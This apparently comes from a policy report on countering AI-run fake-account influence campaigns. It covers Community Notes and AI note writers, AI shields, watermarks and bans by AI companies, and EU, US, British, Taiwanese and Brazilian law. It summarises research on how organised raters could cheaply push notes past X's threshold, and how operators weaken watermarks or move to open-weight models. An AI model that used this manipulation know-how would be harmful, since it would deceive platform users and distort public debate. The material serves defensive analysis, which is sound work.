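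Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes, while users' ratings still determine which notes appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, report that AI writers helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86% in about a year. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a helpful note had only AI-written ones.

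Developers of these AI writers cannot simply flood the system with notes. Before publishing, their systems must pass checks for working links, abuse and opinionated language on 50 notes. After that, the daily quota depends on the share of their notes that people find helpful, minus the share they find unhelpful. A net rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an independent AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters across the political spectrum liked the AI notes more on average, though the advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters. Yet 13.07% of the AI notes qualified for display, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. At the time, X let AI systems write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so AI notes tended to arrive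 later and collect fewer ratings.

Organised raters can suppress helpful notes on X or get low-scoring ones displayed. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings and found that if 5–20% of raters were dishonest, they could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, used real ratings to estimate how easily accounts controlled by one operator could fake agreement between opposing sides. Fewer than ten extra ratings per note could have lifted as many as 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold for display. The estimated cost was about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone numbers.

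Both studies tested the core algorithm without all of X's other safeguards, so the real system should be harder to manipulate. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, also helped X add a defence. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings X requested from contributors, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an operator would need about 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of roughly $3,000 per note, even if X could not tell which accounts were fake.

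Fact-checking notes are a poor defence against fake accounts that create a false majority without making false claims. If 500 fake residents write that the mayor should resign, a fact-checker has nothing to correct, but the posts still mislead readers about how many people agree.

### AI shields

Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably came from a swarm of AI agents, briefly explain why, and let users hide them or move them down the feed. A shield could score posts on the user's own device, so that nobody else would learn what the user reads. Users' anonymised feedback could also contribute to a public early-warning system.

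A swarm could corrupt that feedback by approving its own posts and reporting its opponents. Suppose 40 real users report a campaign's post as fake, and the operator's 400 accounts mark it as genuine. A system that counted every response equally would calculate that 91% of users trusted the post. The same accounts could then report a real protest group until shields began hiding it.

Limiting each verified person to one response would make this more expensive, but the limit would have the same weaknesses as proof of personhood. Shields would also repeat the false flags of the detectors they rely on. A user who hid every flagged post might see so few genuine opponents that their own side looked like the majority.

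### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a hidden signal showing that a model produced a text, image or video. A provenance record is attached to a file and describes where the file came from and how it has changed. Both can help with deepfakes. For example, a news organisation could sign its videos so that viewers could check whether a video with its logo was genuine.

Watermarks are of limited use against a swarm. Operators can alter AI-written text to weaken a watermark, and with some open-source models they can remove the code that adds it. Adler and colleagues also point out that fake accounts may only share real people's posts, in which case there would be no AI-generated content to detect, even though the apparent support would be false.

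### What AI companies can stop

An AI company may see an operation before any platform, when the operator asks a model to invent personas, choose targets or write software to run the accounts. The company can refuse the request, ban the operator and warn others. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Such warnings can lead to further discoveries. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan posts.

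The company loses this view if the operator moves to a downloadable (open-weight) model, like those the Chinese teams ran privately. Such models are already good enough for some of the work, including the coordination in Orlando and colleagues' simulations. A ban may still delay an operator and cut off access to better models, but it cannot take away a model the operator has already downloaded.

Stolen access is a different problem because the requests seem to come from a legitimate customer. In one hacking case, Anthropic found that criminals had used a stolen key to a company's AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An influence operator could hide in the same way until the customer or the AI company noticed unusual activity.

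The number of banned operators does not measure how much influence the bans prevented. If a company knows which public accounts an operation uses, it could work with the platform to compare how much those accounts post, and how varied their posts are, before and after the ban. If neither changed, the operator had probably found another model. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that leading developers run standard persuasiveness tests on their models. These tests could reveal risks before release but would not show who later misused the model.

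### Evidence for each measure

| Measure | Evidence | Does it depend on detecting fake accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Takedowns | Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but this does not measure lasting effects | Yes |
| Stricter phone verification | Codes cost $0.08 in Russia and $4.93 in Japan | No |
| Posting limits and fees | Cost calculations only | No |
| Checks on suspected bots | In use at X and Reddit, but usage alone does not show an effect | Yes, to choose whom to check |
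| Proof of personhood | A detailed design, and early use for identity checks on Zoom | No, but credentials can change hands |
| Labels for automated accounts | People replied less to an openly automated account on Reddit | No for registered bots, yes for hidden ones |
| Account location | Mismatched accounts posted 13.1% less, with no significant change in engagement per post | No, but X has to infer the location correctly |
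| Discounting fake engagement | Proposal by Schroeder and colleagues | Yes |
| Ending payments | Proposal by Schroeder and colleagues | Yes |
| Community Notes | 46% fewer reposts after a note appears, but X had published only 8.3% of notes by January 2025 | No, though organised raters can interfere |
| AI-written notes | Helped raise the number of helpful notes by 86% | No, though organised raters can interfere |
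| AI shields | Proposal by Schroeder and colleagues | Yes |
| Watermarks and provenance records | Known ways to evade watermarks | No, they identify content, not accounts |
| Bans by AI companies | Anthropic reported nine influence operations in 2026, but not how much influence the bans prevented | Yes, through the operator's use of the model |

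## Laws and public institutions

Platforms and AI companies are free to adopt or drop most of these measures unless a law requires them. The European Union has written the most detailed requirements. The United States relies on narrower state laws and on criminal prosecutions, and its federal government has closed or shrunk the main units that tracked foreign influence. Lawmakers wrote these laws mostly for other problems. If the laws cover an AI swarm at all, they do so by regulating the platform it uses, the AI system behind it or its funding.

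### The EU's Digital Services Act

Since August 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has placed its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require these services to assess every year how they could harm elections and public debate, including through fake or automated accounts, and to take reasonable measures against those risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

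When a bot network gets through, the platform has broken the law only if it assessed the risk badly or did too little about it. Proving this can take the Commission a long time. It opened a case against TikTok 11 days after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election. The case covers coordinated manipulation of TikTok's recommendations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*. More than a year later, the investigation was still going on (Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026)). TikTok had taken some measures by then, but Dan Barna, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, called for "rapid response mechanisms, not post-factum findings" in Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in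 Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

The first fine under the DSA went to X in December 2025. BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that the Commission fined the company €120 million for three breaches: the deceptive design of its blue checkmark, poor transparency about advertising, and failure to give researchers access to public data. The checkmark mattered for fake accounts because anyone could buy what looked like proof of identity. But the fine was not for failing to find or remove bot networks, and a broader investigation of X, begun in 2023, is unfinished. X has renamed its "verified" users "premium" and appealed the fine. The US government plans to support the appeal, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

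X also had to propose remedies. In its plan, it promised eligible researchers free access to public data, faster decisions on their applications, and an end to contract terms that forbid them to collect the data automatically. The board of national regulators thought the plan insufficient, mainly because its auditing arrangements were weak. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 after clarifying several points (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until January 2027 to carry it out.

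Researchers need more than public posts to find coordinated accounts. Rules described in the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) let qualified researchers apply for platforms' internal data to study systemic risks. This data could include registration and device records, which outsiders rarely see. However, a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem.

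The Commission has come closer to addressing bot networks in a case about scams. On 3 December 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from fraudulent advertisements, partly because Meta lacked measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of such ads, often automatically (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). If the finding stands, the same reasoning could apply to fake accounts that post political content, though harm would be harder to prove than in scam cases, where victims can document their financial losses.

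### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans harmful manipulation and deception by AI systems. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It covers anyone who sells or uses such a system in the EU, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI is poorly suited to most influence operations. Under Article 5, the system must distort people's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would have trouble proving this about fake accounts that made a view look slightly more popular than it was.

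Article 50 has a lower threshold, because it requires disclosure whether or not anyone suffers harm. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a package that postponed parts of the AI Act (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), but most of Article 50 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* explains that the package delayed only the duty to mark AI output, and only for systems already on the market. That delay ended on 2 December, so all the duties below now apply.

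| Duty | Who has to comply | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI | The provider, who develops the system | When it is obvious |
| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it | The provider | Standard editing help, such as spelling correction |
| Disclose deepfakes | The deployer, who uses the system | Lighter rules for art and satire |
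| Disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | The deployer | Text under human review or editorial control, for which someone takes editorial responsibility |

Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement began only four months ago, so little is known yet about how well the duties work.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who counts as a provider or deployer. An organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use is a provider. An operator who builds software to run fake accounts would therefore be responsible for disclosing that AI runs them. The obligations also apply to operators outside the EU if they expect people in the EU to see the output, and this includes operators who post a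 deepfake on the open internet.

These duties do not cover everyone behind an operation. A company that hires an advertising agency and lets it decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. By the same logic, an agency like LKM, which ran the French network of fake news sites, would have these duties, but clients who only paid for favourable coverage would not. A platform that only hosts other people's AI content is not a deployer either, nor is someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

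It is also uncertain whether Article 50 covers actions, such as fake likes, as well as words. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act* argues that the duty to mark AI output probably extends to what agents do in a browser, but acknowledges that the law is unclear. According to Conventus Law, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would have required an agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person was reasonably foreseeable. That requirement would cover replies to strangers, but not necessarily likes.

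### EU rules on political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Each political ad must carry a label identifying the sponsor and the election it concerns, and readers must be able to find out how much the sponsor paid. The rules cover paid posts by influencers as well as ordinary advertisements. They apply to everyone involved in supplying an ad, so an agency has to ask its client whether a message is political and keep records of the answer. In the three months before a vote, agencies and publishers generally may not sell political ads to sponsors from outside the EU.

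National authorities enforce the regulation and can impose fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU, citing the burden of the rules, which is the regulation's most visible effect so far. This closed one route for hidden sponsors, but also for small parties that relied on cheap advertising. The regulation exempts unpaid personal opinions, and fake accounts present their posts as such opinions.

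### State bot laws and the First Amendment

California's bot law has been in force since July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate with people in the state while hiding that it is a bot, if the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. Operators can comply by disclosing that the account is automated. There is no well-known case of the law being used against an influence operation.

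The law counts an account as a bot only if a person is responsible for almost none of its posts and actions, so an operator could argue that an account run partly by staff is exempt. The law also does not cover political posts that do not aim to influence a vote, such as posts that fake local opposition to a data centre. It does not require platforms to look for bots. Newer laws in Utah and Maine require businesses to disclose AI chatbots in dealings with consumers, but do not cover politics.

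The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how states can regulate bots. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A law that made all users reveal their names would probably fail for the same reason. California's bot disclosure law avoids this problem because it doesn't require a bot to reveal who runs it. Attempts to regulate the content of AI posts have fared worse in court. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-altered election material.

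The First Amendment also limits laws that regulate platforms instead of speakers. In 2019, a federal appeals court stopped Maryland from making newspapers' websites publish details of the political ads they carried. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. An American version of the DSA's duty to reduce risks to public debate would therefore face a serious challenge. Foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda, and a platform may not know which accounts are foreign.

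### The closing of federal units

Several US agencies used to investigate foreign influence operations or warn the public about them. Most of that work ended or shrank within a year.

| Unit | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Exposed foreign propaganda, mostly abroad | Closed in December 2024 when Congress did not renew it; its smaller successor closed in April 2025 |
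| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert operations and shared leads with platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Election misinformation staff at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Helped election officials respond to false claims | CISA put them on leave in February 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinated the intelligence agencies' assessments | Its parent office announced in August 2025 that it would fold the centre's work into other teams |

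The Trump administration said such units had helped censor Americans or could be used for political ends. Critics had made a similar argument in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit over officials who urged platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed that case in 2024 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused their particular losses, so it did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

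The units also did work that outsiders cannot easily replace. In October 2024, the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies announced that Russian operators had made a fake video of someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania. The video had appeared only about a day earlier. Outside researchers can trace how such a video spreads, but they cannot intercept messages or demand bank records. In Jackson and Hendrix, Jackson says the government "may have dismantled much of its capacity". Her caution is warranted because the intelligence agencies still collect information and do not publish how many people work on the subject.

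### Britain, Taiwan and Brazil

Britain's National Security Act 2023 made foreign interference a crime. This includes, for example, using a false identity on behalf of a foreign power to influence how people vote. Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act has required platforms to assess and reduce the risk of such content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But the platforms' duty applies only if they can infer that a foreign power is involved, so an identical network run by a British party would fall outside it.

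Taiwan's Anti-Infiltration Act, in force since January 2020, makes it a crime to campaign, lobby or make political donations on the instructions or with the money of a hostile foreign power, punishable by up to five years in prison. The law targets local partners, whom Taiwan's courts can reach even when the sponsor in China is out of reach. Prosecutors still have to prove the connection to the sponsor, which is difficult if the money passes through several companies.

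Brazil has a specialised electoral court with unusual power to act during a campaign. During the 2026 presidential runoff, the Superior Electoral Court ordered Meta not to limit the reach of candidates' posts without justification, and ruled that algorithms may not recommend candidates. Meta blamed the disputed incidents on technical failures, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). The orders concerned the platform's own ranking, not fake accounts, but they show that a public body can intervene before a vote. The EU's investigation of TikTok, by contrast, started after one. Acting this quickly means that a few judges have to decide on thin evidence, in the weeks when a mistake could do the most damage.

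### Why disclosure laws miss hidden operators

Laws that require people to disclose their use of AI change the behaviour of honest users most. A shop that uses a chatbot is easy to trace and has a reason to comply. An operator who runs fake accounts from another country already breaks the platforms' rules, and labelling the accounts would defeat their purpose. Disclosure laws might even help such an operator, if people get used to labels on AI posts and assume that unlabelled posts come from humans.

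A large fine does little to deter someone who is unlikely to pay it. If authorities identified and collected from one hidden operator in 1,000, the AI Act's €15 million maximum fine would mean an expected cost of €15,000, which a well-funded operator could afford. Criminal law has the same weakness. In 2018, the US Justice Department charged 13 Russians over the Internet Research Agency's campaign, and none of them has stood trial.

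Governments have had more success acting against people and services within their jurisdiction. In July 2024, the US Justice Department seized two internet domains that a Russian bot farm used to set up fake accounts on X, many with AI-assisted profiles. Investigators identified 968 accounts, and X suspended them. Two months later, prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee that published videos by American influencers. The employees were abroad, but the company shut down within days.

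Regulators also target sellers of fake engagement. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with the head of Devumi, a company that had sold fake followers and views. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned selling or buying such fake signs of influence when they could be used for a commercial purpose, so a politician who buys a million views may fall outside it. In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues make disrupting this market a priority because sellers offer everything from extra likes to complete operations at low prices.

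Such rules do little against a government that builds its own network with downloaded models and its own staff, because it needs no seller and pays nobody abroad. Duties on platforms are the main legal tool left for that kind of operator.

### An observatory and market penalties

Regulators need evidence before they can act, and platforms hold most of it. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-profit groups and international institutions that would collect evidence of influence operations in a standard form. Approved researchers could study sensitive data in a protected environment. Journalists and whistleblowers would add evidence that technical data cannot provide. An impartial international body would investigate severe cross-border incidents and publish its findings.

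The observatory could not punish anyone, but national regulators would use its reports to decide on fines or sanctions. This could make its findings more credible, because it would gain nothing from a penalty. But the proposal does not specify who would pay for the observatory, who would appoint the investigators, or what would happen if a platform refused to share data. Without the backing of a law like the DSA, the observatory would depend on voluntary cooperation, which Schroeder and colleagues consider inadequate.

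They also suggest barring platforms that do not comply from advertising markets or app stores, which would be a stronger penalty than a fine. A platform can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but it can hardly operate without advertisers or new users. The companies that run ad exchanges and app stores are also few and easy to find.

The United States has already tried something similar, for a different reason. A 2024 law barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the risk to users' data rather than the fear of propaganda. The app went offline in the country for less than a day, and President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law while a sale was negotiated. The threat of a ban was clearly powerful, but one politician ended up deciding whether 170 million Americans could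 use the app.

### When the government is the operator

Such discretion is the main argument against giving governments strong powers over platforms. Schroeder and colleagues warn that politicians could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms, and that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of manipulation. A governing party that benefits from fake accounts has little reason to pass a strict law or enforce it against itself. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want safeguards to cover parties, officeholders and their contractors. Foreign interference laws like those in Britain and Taiwan would miss most domestic operations, which made up the majority of the networks Meta had disrupted by late 2022.

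Opponents of the DSA see this danger in Europe too. Trump described the fine on X as censorship, and the US State Department later announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. The fine is weak evidence of censorship, because none of the three breaches concerned which opinions X allowed. The duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" is more open to abuse, since a regulator has to decide what counts as harm to public debate.

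Regulators can limit this risk by judging how accounts behave instead of whether their posts are true. Schroeder and colleagues would have them check whether accounts are independent and authentic. But detectors also flag real movements that coordinate openly, and a government could choose which flags to pursue. The DSA offers some protection, because users whose accounts a platform suspends have a right to an explanation and an appeal. Schroeder and colleagues are most wary of AI agents that would answer a campaign with openly labelled counter-messages. They write that a government could use such agents to suppress dissent or promote the people in power.

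These objections are strongest where courts, regulators and the press are weak. In the Africa study, Schroeder and colleagues describe how Ethiopia's government, which had relied on censorship and internet shutdowns, began shaping debate as well. It organised a "media army", paid activists and influencers, and used the language of fact-checking in its own messages. If a law let this government decide which accounts were inauthentic, the decision would rest with one of the country's largest operators of influence campaigns.

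Governments can also retaliate when platforms enforce rules against them. Before Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook removed accounts linked to the government, and the authorities responded by blocking social media for every user. Anonymity matters more under such governments. Opponents of Egypt's government used accounts without personal details and deleted their posts calling for protests. The researchers therefore want any identity check to allow pseudonyms, with legal protection against unmasking.

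Mali, by contrast, has a fragmented information environment, with armed conflict, competing domestic and foreign actors, and few institutions that people trust to settle what is true. Even a well-meant law would need a capable body to enforce it. A country with a small advertising market also has much less power over a global platform than the EU does, and according to the study, platforms have rarely made African countries a priority.

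Schroeder and colleagues suggest that regional bodies could share the work. The African Union, the West African bloc ECOWAS and its East African counterpart IGAD already cooperate on election observation or peace talks, and could add joint monitoring and early warnings about AI-run campaigns. Membership is an obstacle. Mali left ECOWAS in January 2025. Ethiopia belongs to both IGAD and the African Union, so their monitors would answer partly to a government they might have to expose.

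The study also recommends supporting community radio, local fact-checkers and journalists, which would not require new powers over speech. But these groups need protection as well as money. Research from Mali and Ethiopia that the study cites found that pressure on fact-checkers, along with a lack of reliable sources, can lead them to avoid sensitive political claims.
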